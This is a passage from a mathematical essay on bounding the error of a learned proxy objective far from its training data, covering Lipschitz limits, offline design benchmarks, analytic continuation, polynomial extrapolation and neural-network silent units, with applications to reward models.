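Smoothness can offset high dimension, but V must be very smooth. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* gives the best achievable rate for learning V from n noisy observations in d dimensions when V has smoothness β, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. The mean squared error shrinks as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), so reducing the typical error tenfold takes 10^(2 + d/β) times as much data. With β = 1, that is 10,000 times as much in two dimensions and a trillion times as much in ten. With β = 10 in ten dimensions, it is a thousand times as much. These figures are for the average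 error over the region the data cover, not for the error at the chosen point.

Requiring the function to be convex as well as limited in slope doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a result by Balkanski and Singer about convex functions on a cube with values between 0 and 1. Convex functions have no misleading local minima, and an algorithm that can query one can find its minimum efficiently. Balkanski and Singer construct a class of these functions that a learner can predict well on average from a modest number of samples. But no algorithm given only samples is guaranteed to get within about 0.5 of the minimum value unless the number of samples grows exponentially with dimension. This is true even if the functions are also Lipschitz. The location of the minimum depends on how the function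 groups its coordinates, and random samples almost never reveal the part of the grouping that matters.

Qian and colleagues respond by requiring accuracy only at the points the optimizer visits. Suppose the aim is to minimize a convex V, with slope at most G, over a region of diameter D. If the gradients of U and V differ by at most ζ at each point that gradient descent visits, T steps on U end within (G + ζ)D/√T + ζD of the minimum of V. With G = D = 1, ζ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, this bound is about 0.02 in any dimension. However, the path depends on U, and samples from a fixed distribution may not cover it. They describe the theorem as motivation for their practical method and do not claim that the method meets the theorem's conditions.

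### Where the constants and the distance come from

Every bound so far depends on L_V, and data from S can't give an upper limit on it. The largest slope between any two data points is only a lower limit. In the quartic example, V is nowhere steeper than 1.08 on [−1, 1]. A developer who took that as L_V, with L_U = 1, would calculate an error of at most 8.34 at x = 5. The actual error there is 12.50, because V reaches a slope of −9 at x = 5. On the whole interval from −5 to 5, the correct L_V is 11, which gives a valid but useless bound of 48.

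Samples also give only a lower bound on the norm ‖V‖, because the norm of the fitted function never exceeds it. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) assumes a known upper bound on ‖V‖, as do several earlier papers it cites. Wenzel and colleagues object that such a bound is rarely available, and that the rules of thumb used instead invalidate the safety guarantees built on it. They propose fitting V on finer and finer grids and extrapolating the norm of the fit to its limit. This requires noise-free samples from the whole region and a V somewhat smoother than the kernel demands. The method suits an engineer replacing a slow but exact calculation with a fast approximation, but it can't provide a bound for a region that nobody has sampled.

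The developer has U and can in principle measure or restrict L_U. For neural networks trained without such a restriction, L_U can be very large. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to change a network's output a lot. If a change of 0.01 in the input moves the score by 1, L_U is at least 100, and the bound of 0.21 from the start of this section becomes 10.11. *RoMA* (2021) presents a method for design problems, motivated by the observation that following the gradient of a fitted network easily leads to such inputs. Making U smoother reduces only the L_U term, so even a perfectly flat proxy can have an error of up to ε + L_V·d.

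All these constants depend on the choice of distance. A prescription for 10 mg and one for 100 mg differ by one character, while two paraphrases of the same advice may differ in every word. If distance is the number of changed characters, L_V must be large enough to allow for the difference in value between a treatment and an overdose, which makes the bound very loose for the paraphrases. A representation that places paraphrases close together might help, but it might also place the two prescriptions close together.

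A distance learned from data may also leave out a variable that matters. Sanjuan and colleagues predict breeding results on pig farms from monthly records. They give each variable a weight in the distance and choose the weights that predict best, which can leave some variables with a weight of zero. Options that differ only in such a variable are at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition forces them to have equal value. A variable that never changed in the training data can't improve predictions there, so this procedure gives no reason to keep it, even if an optimizer could later change it drastically.

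Slope limits also fit poorly with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of optimization pressure for language models. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) points out that a Lipschitz limit controls expected value when probability moves only a short distance, and KL divergence ignores distance. An earlier version of the paper combined the two by mistake. Suppose a policy moves from even odds between two responses to 60:40, a divergence of 0.02. If L_V is 1 and the responses are 1 apart, expected value changes by at most 0.1. If they are 100 apart, it can change by as much as 10 at the same divergence.

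### Learned objectives in offline design

Engineers face this problem when they design proteins, materials or robots from a fixed set of past experiments. They fit a surrogate, which serves as U, search for a design with a high predicted score, and then test it. The test measures V at the chosen point, but such a measurement is usually missing for human values.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes how the search goes wrong. Workable designs occupy a thin sheet in a high-dimensional space. Data from the sheet provide little information about designs off it, so the surrogate may predict high scores there. Gradient ascent then follows those predictions to designs that perform badly or are invalid.

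During training, their method repeatedly takes designs from the data, modifies them with 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, and trains the surrogate to score the resulting designs lower and the training designs higher. The final search starts from the best training design and takes the same number of steps, so it stays in the region where training has lowered the scores. Lowering them too little leaves some designs overrated, while lowering them too much keeps the search from moving beyond the training data.

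They prove that, with enough pressure, the average score of the designs found this way is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that V and the surrogate are both Lipschitz. They don't say how much pressure is enough for an unknown V, and their result limits overrating only on average. They also doubt that smoothing the surrogate, the usual defence against adversarial examples, would work when V is not smooth.

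Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five tasks from Design-Bench, a standard benchmark. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score is the true value of the best one, averaged over eight runs. Scores are scaled so that 0 and 1 correspond to the worst and best designs in a larger data set, and the methods are given only part of that set. The table includes their own method, UGTL, which learns from sequences of neighbouring training designs that tend to improve along the sequence.

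| Task | Best training design | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative model | RoMA (smoothed surrogate) | UGTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, 60 dimensions | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.916 | 0.430 | 0.958 |
| D'Kitty robot, 56 dimensions | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.955 |
| Superconductor, 86 dimensions | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.460 | 0.494 | 0.535 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.665 | 0.956 |
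| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.553 | 0.674 |
| Average rank of 25 | – | 12.0 | 10.3 | 20.1 | 3.1 |

On the Ant task, the best of the 128 designs proposed by plain gradient ascent scored 0.273, although the training data contained a design that scored 0.565. The conservative model prevented this drop. Plain gradient ascent caused little such drop on the eight-letter DNA task, where the training data contain 32,898 of the 65,536 possible sequences, about half. The Ant data contain 10,004 designs, whereas a grid with ten points per axis would need 10^60.

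Dimension doesn't explain every result, since plain ascent beat the conservative model on superconductors, the task with the most dimensions. The grading may be part of the reason, because the "true" value in the 2021 version of this task came from a random forest, another model fitted to data. A random forest predicts averages of measured values, so it can't rate even an absurd material below the worst one in its data. The 2021 experiments on fluorescent proteins also used a trained network to score designs, and plain ascent and the conservative model both scored 0.864. *Generative Models as Adaptive Trust Regions for Discrete Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) cautions that a high predicted score does not show that a protein works without a laboratory test, and adds artificial tasks in which a computer can check whether a design is feasible.

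Results also depend on the optimizer. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search on an ordinary surrogate, averaged 1.712 on the Ant task, far above anything in the data, though with a standard deviation of 0.754 between runs. On D'Kitty it scored 0.725, well below the best training design. Taking the best of 128 proposals also makes every method look better, because it uses V to make the final choice. Choosing the single design with the highest predicted score could give much worse results.

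RoMA's poor ranking is evidence against relying on a smooth surrogate alone, though RoMA is only one way of smoothing. Two later proposals penalize other kinds of sensitivity. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) favors, among surrogates that fit the data equally well, the one whose predictions change least under the worst perturbation. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) limits how much predictions change when the network's weights change, which differs from L_U. *ROOT* (2025) trains a model to turn poor designs into good ones, using extra examples from Gaussian processes. It had the best score of all 25 methods on D'Kitty, 0.971, and an average rank of 7.1.

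None of these methods gives a usable number for the error at the chosen design. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) measures it with an audit. The audit repeatedly draws a pool of candidates, lets the surrogate choose a winner, and compares the winner's true value with that of a fresh candidate. Ma and Zhao tested it on problems where they knew the true value of every option, including 15,625 neural-network designs. Across 432 fitted surrogates, the audit's results had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with how well the surrogate's choices turned out. R², the usual measure of fit, had a correlation with regret as low as 0.33 in one setting. Each round of the audit takes two true evaluations. The result holds only for the surrogate and the kind of candidates tested, so the developer has to repeat the audit after retraining the surrogate or when the optimizer searches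 somewhere new.

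## Analytic functions outside the region of the data

Limits on slope and curvature give weak bounds far from S because a function can satisfy them and still behave differently there than it does on S. Analytic functions are much more constrained. A function is analytic if, around every point, its Taylor series (the sum of powers built from its derivatives at that point) converges to the function itself. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are analytic, and so are their sums and products.

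If two functions are analytic on the whole line and agree exactly on an interval, however short, they agree everywhere. Their derivatives match inside the interval, so their Taylor series match too, and a series centred near the edge determines the values a little way beyond it. Repeating this step extends the agreement to the whole line. The argument doesn't apply to the smooth bump from the first section because the bump isn't analytic. At its edge every derivative is zero, so the Taylor series there is zero, yet the bump is positive just inside.

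If U and V were both analytic and equal throughout S, they would be equal everywhere and there would be no regret. But real data are finite and inexact. Adding any multiple of (x − x₁)⋯(x − x_n) to V leaves its values at the observed points x₁, …, x_n unchanged. *On the optimal analytic continuation from discrete data* (2021) derives the best possible error bounds for extrapolating functions in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space from such data.

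### Approximate agreement fixes nothing

Error in the data limits extrapolation more than having only finitely many data points does. Trefethen (2019) proves in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* that knowing an analytic function to within ε on S, however small ε > 0 is, gives no bound on its value at any point outside S.

A single power of x shows this when S is the interval [−1, 1]. The function εxⁿ never exceeds ε in absolute value on S. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and n = 40, it is about 1.1 million at x = 2, and increasing n makes it arbitrarily large at any point beyond 1. V and V + εx⁴⁰ are both analytic, and their difference on S determines their difference everywhere else, but on S it is too small for a developer whose measurements are accurate to 10⁻⁶ to detect.

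### A limit on size restores control

The example works because εx⁴⁰ becomes enormous. Suppose the developer also knows that the error can't be enormous in some region Ω around S. This region has to include complex numbers, because a Taylor series also accepts complex inputs. An analytic function therefore extends some way off the real line, and it can be very large there even if it stays small on the line. For example, 1/(1 + x²) lies between 0 and 1 for real x but is infinite at x = i and x = −i.

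Suppose the error e is at most ε in size on S and at most 1 throughout Ω, for instance because neither U nor V exceeds ½ in size there. Trefethen proves that, at any point z in Ω outside S,

|e(z)| ≤ ε^α(z)

where α(z) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on S, Ω and z but not on the particular functions. In the cases below it is close to 1 next to S and falls towards 0 with distance. If ε = 10⁻⁶, the developer has six accurate digits on S, and three of them survive at a point where α is ½. If the limit on size is B instead of 1, the bound becomes B^(1−α)·ε^α.

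For a disk, the exponent comes from the three-circles theorem, which Jacques Hadamard announced in 1896 without a proof. Let S be the disk |z| ≤ 1 and Ω the disk |z| < R. The substitution w = log z / log R, or equivalently z = R^w, maps the circles |z| = 1 and |z| = R to the vertical lines Re w = 0 and Re w = 1, which bound a strip. The next step is to multiply e by ε^w, whose absolute value is ε raised to the real part of w.

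- On the left line, |e| is at most ε and the multiplier has size 1, so the product is at most ε.
- On the right line, |e| is at most 1 and the multiplier has size ε, so the product is again at most ε.

By the maximum modulus principle, a bounded analytic function on such a strip is nowhere larger than its limit on the two edges. The product is therefore at most ε everywhere between the lines. Dividing by the multiplier leaves |e| ≤ ε^(1 − Re w), and since Re w = log|z| / log R,

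α(z) = 1 − log|z| / log R

The function (z/R)ⁿ meets this bound exactly when R⁻ⁿ = ε, so no better exponent is possible.

The quartic example from the first section comes close to this worst case. Its error, 0.02x⁴ − 0.004, is at most 0.024 in size on the unit disk and at most about 200 on the disk of radius 10. At distance 5 from the centre, α is 0.30, so the bound is 200^0.70 × 0.024^0.30, or about 13.2. The actual error at x = 5 is 12.50. A developer who knew the figure of 200 could have predicted the failure closely, but could not have learned that figure from measurements on [−1, 1].

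### Disks and strips

In a disk, the number of accurate digits falls linearly with log|z|. If R = 10, half remain at |z| = 3.16. This mild loss depends on Ω extending far from S in every direction, including the imaginary ones.

Trefethen contrasts the disk with an infinite half-strip of width 2, with the data on the segment at its closed end. At distance x along the centre line, α is approximately (4/π)·e^(−πx/2), so the number of accurate digits drops by a factor of 10 every 1.47 units. At a distance of 2π it has dropped by a factor of about 15,000, so keeping three digits there would require 45,000 digits in the data. A change of coordinates turns one problem into the other, but moving along the strip at a steady rate corresponds to approaching the disk's outer edge exponentially fast.

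The table gives the exponent and the bound for ε = 10⁻⁶ and a size limit of 1.

| Distance beyond the data | Disk of radius 10 | Half-strip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α = 0.70, bound 0.00006 | α = 0.25, bound 0.03 |
| 2 | α = 0.52, bound 0.0007 | α = 0.055, bound 0.47 |
| 4 | α = 0.30, bound 0.016 | α = 0.002, bound 0.97 |

The strip is the relevant shape for a function that may change abruptly anywhere along the line. The function tanh(x/0.1), a step over a few tenths of a unit, is infinite at about ±0.16i. If V could contain such steps anywhere, we could safely assume analyticity only in the strip within 0.16 of the real line. One unit of distance is then more than six times the strip's half-width, and by the half-strip formula it divides the number of accurate digits by about 17,000.

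Extending the function in small stages loses even more accuracy. The classical method, due to Weierstrass, uses a Taylor series at one point to calculate the function nearby, builds a new series there, and repeats. Trefethen calculates that along a channel of the same width, even with the best choice of steps, this divides the number of accurate digits by about 26 million over a distance of 2π.

### Noisy samples on an interval

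*Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (Demanet and Townsend, 2016) treats the case closest to learning a proxy. The developer has N + 1 evenly spaced samples of V on [−1, 1], each wrong by at most ε, and wants to estimate V at a point x > 1. The region Ω is a Bernstein ellipse with foci at −1 and 1 and half-axes that add up to ρ, so it crosses the real line at ±(ρ + 1/ρ)/2. V is analytic in Ω, and |V| is at most Q there.

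The method fits a polynomial by least squares. Its degree M is the smaller of ½√N and log(Q/ε)/log ρ, rounded down. Let r = (x + √(x² − 1))/ρ, which is below 1 inside the ellipse. As M increases, the error from leaving out the terms of V above degree M shrinks like Q·r^M, while the error from noise in the fitted terms grows like ε·(ρr)^M. The second value, log(Q/ε)/log ρ, is the degree at which these errors are about equal.

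For ρ = 1 + √2, Q = 1, x = 1.2 and ε = 10⁻⁶, r is 0.77 and ρr is 1.86. Without constants, the two errors are as follows.

| Degree M | Error from omitted terms | Error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.0056 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.0015 | 5.7 |

The formula gives M = 15. A developer who used degree 25, hoping for a closer fit, would get an error several times larger than V itself.

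With enough samples, Demanet and Townsend prove that the error at x is at most a constant times Q/(1 − r) · (ε/Q)^α(x), where

α(x) = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1)) / log ρ

The "constant" also grows slowly as ε shrinks, like a power of log(1/ε). In the example, α is 0.29 and ε^α is about 0.02. Multiplying by 1/(1 − r) raises this to 0.08, not including the remaining constant. Six digits of accuracy on S become fewer than two at a distance of 0.2. Cutting the error at 1.2 to a tenth would require data about 2,500 times as accurate.

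*Explicit power laws in analytic continuation problems via reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Grabovsky and Hovsepyan, 2019) proves a bound with the same exponent and no logarithmic factor. The bound covers any function that is at most ε on [−1, 1] and at most 1 in the ellipse, so it applies directly to the difference between a proxy and true value, however the developer obtained the proxy.

As ε goes to zero, no other way of using the samples does better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Demanet and Townsend construct a function g that never exceeds ε on [−1, 1] but grows like ε^α(x) beyond it. The same samples, with errors of up to ε, are compatible with both V = g and V = 0. Any prediction at x from those samples is therefore off by at least |g(x)|/2 in one of the two cases. This is the argument with V and W from the first section, restricted to pairs of functions that are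 analytic and bounded in almost the same ellipse.

The function 1/(1 + x²) has the value of ρ used here because the ellipse has to stop at the function's singularities, ±i, which are off the real line. The ellipse crosses the real line at √2, about 1.41, where a graph of the function shows nothing unusual.

Methods designed for functions of that kind can stay accurate farther from the data. Trefethen (2023), in *Numerical analytic continuation*, recommends approximating by rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials and can become infinite at some points. From samples of tanh on [−1, 1], a rational function of degree 7 located the nearest points where tanh is infinite to better than nine decimal places and remained accurate well outside the ellipse. This is consistent with the optimality result, which concerns the worst function in the class, whereas most functions in applications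 have only isolated singularities.

Even so, the approximation stays accurate only a short way beyond the data. Trefethen approximated cos(2πx) on [−2.6, 0] to about 13 digits with a polynomial and with a rational function. The polynomial followed the true curve for about 0.7 of a wavelength beyond the data, and the rational function for about one. Each further wavelength required roughly 13 more digits. By this rule, two accurate digits would give about 0.15 of a wavelength, though his experiments were all at much higher accuracy. *Applications of AAA rational approximation* (2025) reports that no theorem yet supports the rule and that a counterexample has ruled out one promising way of making it precise.

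### When more samples stop helping

The error bound depends on the number of samples N only until ½√N exceeds log(Q/ε)/log ρ, which in the example happens at about 980 samples. More samples can't tighten the bound after that because the errors may follow a pattern. If every measurement is off by g(x), a denser grid only measures V + g more thoroughly. With ε = 0.01, an accuracy that is still hard to achieve in human judgments, the bound at x = 1.2 is about 0.26 no matter how many samples are taken, ignoring constant factors.

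Independent random errors are different, because fitting a polynomial averages them. If each has standard deviation s, the noise term shrinks by a factor of √N, and the estimate converges to V(x) at every point of the real line inside the ellipse. But the degree must also rise, and the amplification (ρr)^M grows exponentially with it. The number of samples must therefore grow exponentially with the degree, which Demanet and Townsend call "quite prohibitive". For s = 0.01 and x = 1.2, balancing the two terms gives roughly 4 billion samples for an error of 0.01, again ignoring constants. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take over 6 million times as many.

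For a reward model, the kind of disagreement among raters therefore matters. Careless clicks average out, but a preference for confident prose that most raters share does not, so it belongs in ε.

### Functions with no singularities

Entire functions, such as polynomials, exponentials and sines, are analytic at every complex number. No ellipse restricts how far they can be extrapolated, but a limit on their growth is still necessary, since εx⁴⁰ is also entire.

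Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar (2018), in *Stable soft extrapolation of entire functions*, assume that |V(z)| never exceeds e^(τ|z|). For a wave such as cos(τx), τ is the frequency. Each sample is V(x) multiplied by a window that decays rapidly away from the centre, plus an error of up to ε. Far from the centre, the error hides the signal, so S has no sharp edge.

They again fit a weighted polynomial and find three regions. In the first, dividing each measurement by the window would already recover V. In the second, the polynomial extrapolates with an error that scales as a power of ε, and the exponent falls with distance. In the third, which they call "forbidden", the samples give essentially no information, and the error bound is no better than the growth limit assumed at the start. The second region ends at a distance proportional to (1/τ)·log(1/ε), apart from a slowly varying factor. They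 prove that no method can meaningfully improve on this.

For a Gaussian window with τ = 0.3 and ε = 10⁻⁵, their formulas put the end of the sampled region at about 3.2 and the start of the forbidden region at about 17. The bound is useful over only part of the range between them. Leaving out constants, it is about 0.13 at x = 5 and passes 1 near x = 7. Between 7 and 17 it improves on the growth limit but is too loose to guide most choices. Five more digits of accuracy (ε = 10⁻¹⁰) move the start of the forbidden region to about 33.

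### Using the theorems for values

These papers all concern numerical analysis, with examples from signal processing, imaging and computation with known functions. None discusses human values or reward models. Applying the theorems to a learned proxy is an inference, and it holds only where the proxy and the true values meet the theorems' conditions.

Suppose they do, with ρ = 1 + √2, a size limit of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶ as before. The error bound then depends on how far the optimizer can reach.

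| Furthest option available | Exponent α | ε^α |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 0.016 | 0.80 |

Regret is at most twice the largest error among the available options, so an optimizer confined to [−1.2, 1.2] has a regret of at most about 0.03, ignoring constant factors. If the optimizer can reach 1.4, this bound rises to 1.6, nearly the most that the size limit allows. The proxy can greatly overrate an option only where α is small, so a highest score there may be an error.

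The theorems also apply along straight lines in many dimensions. If S is a ball of radius 1 and the error is at most ε throughout it, the line through the centre and any outside option crosses S in an interval of length 2, and the one-dimensional bound applies on that line. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, but establishing that the error is at most ε everywhere in the ball takes far more data in high dimensions. The argument also requires options that vary continuously. Written responses have no points between them, and if they are represented in a continuous space, V is undefined at most points in that space.

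Both U and V have to be analytic and bounded in the complex region. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it isn't analytic at its corners. A tanh network is analytic on the real line, but a unit with an input weight of 10 becomes infinite at a distance of 0.16 from that line, which can shrink the region greatly. A developer could avoid this problem by using Demanet and Townsend's polynomial as the proxy. Then only V has to meet the condition, but choosing the polynomial's degree requires knowing ρ and Q, which are properties of V.

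Unlike a Lipschitz constant, ρ could be measured from exact data. Trefethen's 2023 survey restates Bernstein's theorem that if polynomials of degree n fit a function on [−1, 1] with errors that shrink at least as fast as ρ⁻ⁿ, the function is analytic in the whole ellipse. Errors of size ε in the data hide this evidence beyond a degree of about log(1/ε)/log ρ. A developer can see the fit improve up to degree 15 or so, and has to assume that it would keep improving at the same rate.

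The survey also contains a recipe for functions that break such a pattern. The function τ(x) = tanh((π/2)·sinh(3.2x)) is analytic on the whole line and, to 16 digits, equals −1 for x < −1 and +1 for x > 1. Trefethen uses it to join unrelated functions smoothly. The function V(x) = x − 5(1 + τ(x − 2)) uses it to give an analytic version of the change in regime from the first section. On [−1, 1], V differs from x by at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, while beyond 3 it is practically x − 10. A proxy U(x) = x fits S as well as a computer can check. An optimizer that uses U to choose from [−5, 5] picks 5, where V is −5. The maximum of V on that interval is about 1.5, near x = 1.6, so the regret is about 6.5.

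This V is consistent with the theorems. It is infinite at many points 0.49 away from the real line, including two very close to ±0.49i, so the largest ellipse in which it is analytic ends near x = 1.11. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing at x = 5. But a developer who saw only S and assumed a larger ellipse would have found nothing in the data to contradict that.

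## Limits on the capacity of the function class

The first section used two value functions, V and W, that agree on S and differ outside it. If V belonged to a small enough class of functions, the class might contain no such W. Learning theory has several measures of a class's size, but the best-known ones concern prediction on new data from the same distribution as the training data. A class can be small by these measures and still contain such a W.

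### Fresh data and new options

For functions that take only two values, the standard measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of options on which the class contains every possible pattern of values. Suppose the VC dimension is h and a developer draws n examples at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of every function in the class on the whole distribution is within

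√((8/n)·(h·log(2en/h) + log(4/δ)))

of its error rate on the examples. For h = 1, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.04.

Rademacher complexity measures the capacity of a class of real-valued functions. Each of n options xᵢ gets a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1. The complexity is the largest value of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ) that any function f in the class can reach, averaged over the random signs. If it is low, the class can't fit pure noise well, so a good fit to real data usually carries over to fresh data from the same distribution.

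Neither measure limits the error at the option an optimizer picks. *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) gives an example in which exactly one option is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. With a million options, the class has a million functions, one for each possible location of the good option, and its VC dimension is 1. If U belongs to the class but places the good option in the wrong location, it disagrees with V on only two of the million options. The optimizer picks the option that U scores at 1, but its true value is 0, so the loss equals the entire range of V.

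*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a nearly identical class to show that, unlike in ordinary prediction, a learner's total loss can't depend only on the logarithm of the number of functions. It also depends on a second kind of capacity, which is how far agreement on some options determines the values of others.

### Linear classes

Suppose each option has a list of features φ(x), and both V and U are weighted sums of these features. The error is then e(x) = w·φ(x), where w is the difference between the two lists of weights. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the training data, a matrix of average products of features. The mean squared training error is wᵀΣw. If Σ is invertible, we can write w·φ(x) as the product of Σ^½w and Σ^(−½)φ(x), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

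|e(x)| ≤ √(wᵀΣw) · √(φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x))

The first factor is the root-mean-square training error. The second depends only on the features of x and of the training data, and its square is proportional to what statisticians call the leverage of x. The two sides are equal when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹φ(x), so the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions.

For example, suppose the features are the accuracy of an answer and the confidence of its tone, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The second factor is √(2/1.99), or about 1, at (1, 1), where both are high. It rises to √(2/0.01), or about 14, at (1, −1), where accuracy is high and confidence is low.

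Suppose the true value V is accuracy, and the proxy U is 0.29 times accuracy plus 0.71 times confidence. The root-mean-square training error is 0.1, but U gives a score of 0.42 to an answer with accuracy −1 and confidence 1, whose true value is −1. If an optimizer can reach any point within a distance of 10 from the average answer, it picks an accuracy of 3.8 and a confidence of 9.3. This gives a true value of 3.8, although the optimizer could have reached 10.

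When the error comes only from noisy labels, more data of the same kind reduces it, but slowly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a least-squares fit to 10,000 labels has a standard error of 0.01 at (1, 1) and 0.14 at (1, −1). Choosing different training options helps much more. Replacing a tenth of the options with equal numbers at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) cuts the ratio between the two standard errors from 14 to about 3.

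Zhang, Ton and colleagues apply this formula to reward models in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding φ, which represents the prompt and response. They prove that the error is, with high probability, at most b·√(φᵀM⁻¹φ) plus a constant. M is the sum of φφᵀ over the training responses plus a small regularizing term, and b depends on the data and the confidence level. In a synthetic test with known true rewards, the first term tracked the gap between the proxy and true rewards. They then trained a language model to do well under the worst last-layer weights still compatible with the data, and human-assisted evaluations on two data sets favoured this model over one trained in the standard way.

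The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and the constant has to cover any part of V that is not linear in the embedding. Since the constant is the same for every response, it can't help identify the responses where that part matters. M also counts each response separately, whereas preference data depend only on differences. If the two responses to every prompt were equally long, the preferences would contain no information about the weight on length, but M would still make length look well covered as long as length varied between prompts.

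*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that picking the option with the highest fitted score can fail even when rewards are linear. A pessimistic version of this method achieves a nearly optimal rate if the data cover the right features.

### Polynomials

A polynomial of degree n in one variable is linear in the features 1, x, …, xⁿ. A class with a fixed degree excludes the function εx⁴⁰ from the previous section, so approximate agreement now does limit the error elsewhere. If U and V have degree at most n and differ by at most ε on [−1, 1], then at any point x outside that interval

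|U(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε·|Tₙ(x)|

where Tₙ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree n. *Convergence rate for weighted polynomial approximation on the real line* (2020) states this classical inequality along with the formula

Tₙ(x) = ½·[(x + √(x² − 1))ⁿ + (x − √(x² − 1))ⁿ]

The proof uses the fact that Tₙ alternates between +1 and −1 at n + 1 points of [−1, 1]. If the error e were larger than ε·Tₙ in size at some outside point x₀, then some constant c with |c| < 1 would make c·e equal ε·Tₙ at x₀. On [−1, 1], c·e would be smaller than ε in size, so ε·Tₙ − c·e would still change sign n times there. Together with x₀, that makes n + 1 zeros, which is impossible for a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n. The worst case occurs, for instance, when U = V + ε·Tₙ.

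The table gives the factor by which the error can grow.

| Degree | x = 1.1 | x = 1.5 | x = 2 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 7 | 49 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 61.5 | 362 | 47,525 |
| 10 | 42 | 7,564 | 262,087 | 4.5 billion |

A polynomial of degree 10 has only 11 coefficients, so a few hundred examples are enough to predict its average error on fresh data from [−1, 1]. But guaranteeing an error below 0.1 at x = 2 requires keeping the error below about 0.0000004 throughout that interval.

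In the quartic example from the first section, the error is at most 0.016 on S. A developer who knew that V had degree 4 could multiply that bound by T₄(5) = 4,801 and conclude that the error at 5 is at most 77. The actual error is 12.5. A developer who knew only that the degree was at most 10 would get a bound of 72 million.

Sums of a few waves behave similarly. *Optimal Extrapolation Bounds for Sparse Fourier Sums* (2026) includes a theorem by Pál Turán about functions made of k complex waves. If the absolute value of such a function is at most ε at k evenly spaced points, it is at most (2ᵏ − 1)·ε at the next point. If U and V each contain five waves, their difference contains up to ten, so the factor is at most 1,023.

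### Silent units in neural networks

Even this weak kind of control disappears for neural networks. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, w·x − b), so it is zero until the weighted input w·x passes the threshold b. Let S be [−1, 1], and suppose

V(x) = x − 3·max(0, x − 2)

V is a two-layer network with three units, because x itself equals max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The third unit outputs zero for every option in S, so no data from S, however plentiful or exact, can determine its coefficient. U(x) = x is a network of the same kind and fits S perfectly. An optimizer that maximizes U over [−5, 5] picks x = 5, where V is −4. V is 2 at x = 2, so the regret is 6. Changing the coefficient from 3 to 201 raises the regret to 600.

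U may also contain silent units. Small changes to a silent unit's weights leave its output on the training data at zero, so gradient descent on the training error never changes those weights. Anything the unit adds to U outside S therefore comes from its random initial weights. A penalty on large weights can shrink a silent unit in U, but it has no effect on V.

*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) points out that, without further assumptions, even two-layer networks are not guaranteed to extrapolate correctly outside the range of the training data. The paper's own guarantee applies to sums of functions of separate features. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that ReLU networks become linear far out in any direction, but the training data need not determine the slope.

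In many dimensions, a single unit can output zero on a very large number of well-spread options. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses a set of unit vectors in which no two have an inner product above 0.9. For each vector u, the unit max(0, u·x − 0.9) outputs 0.1 at u and zero at all the others. In 20 dimensions, such a set can contain at least 9.7 million vectors. Measuring V at all but one of them could leave its value at the last one undetermined.

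This class is small by the usual measure, Rademacher complexity. For single ReLU units with weights of this size, the complexity is at most 2.83/√n in any dimension, where n is the number of examples, or 0.028 for 10,000 examples.

### Measuring true value at each chosen option

Developers can fit the proxy in rounds. In each round, they let the optimizer choose an option, ask people for its true value, add the answer to the data and refit the proxy. The number of rounds needed depends on how often the optimizer can choose an option whose value the earlier answers don't determine.

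Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension to measure this. They compare it to a politician who must keep giving reporters new information while hiding her true position for as long as possible. An option x is ε-independent of a list of earlier options if the class contains two functions that

- have squared differences on the earlier options adding up to at most ε², and
- differ by more than ε at x.

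Otherwise x is ε-dependent on the list. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence of options in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, each option is ε′-independent of all those before it.

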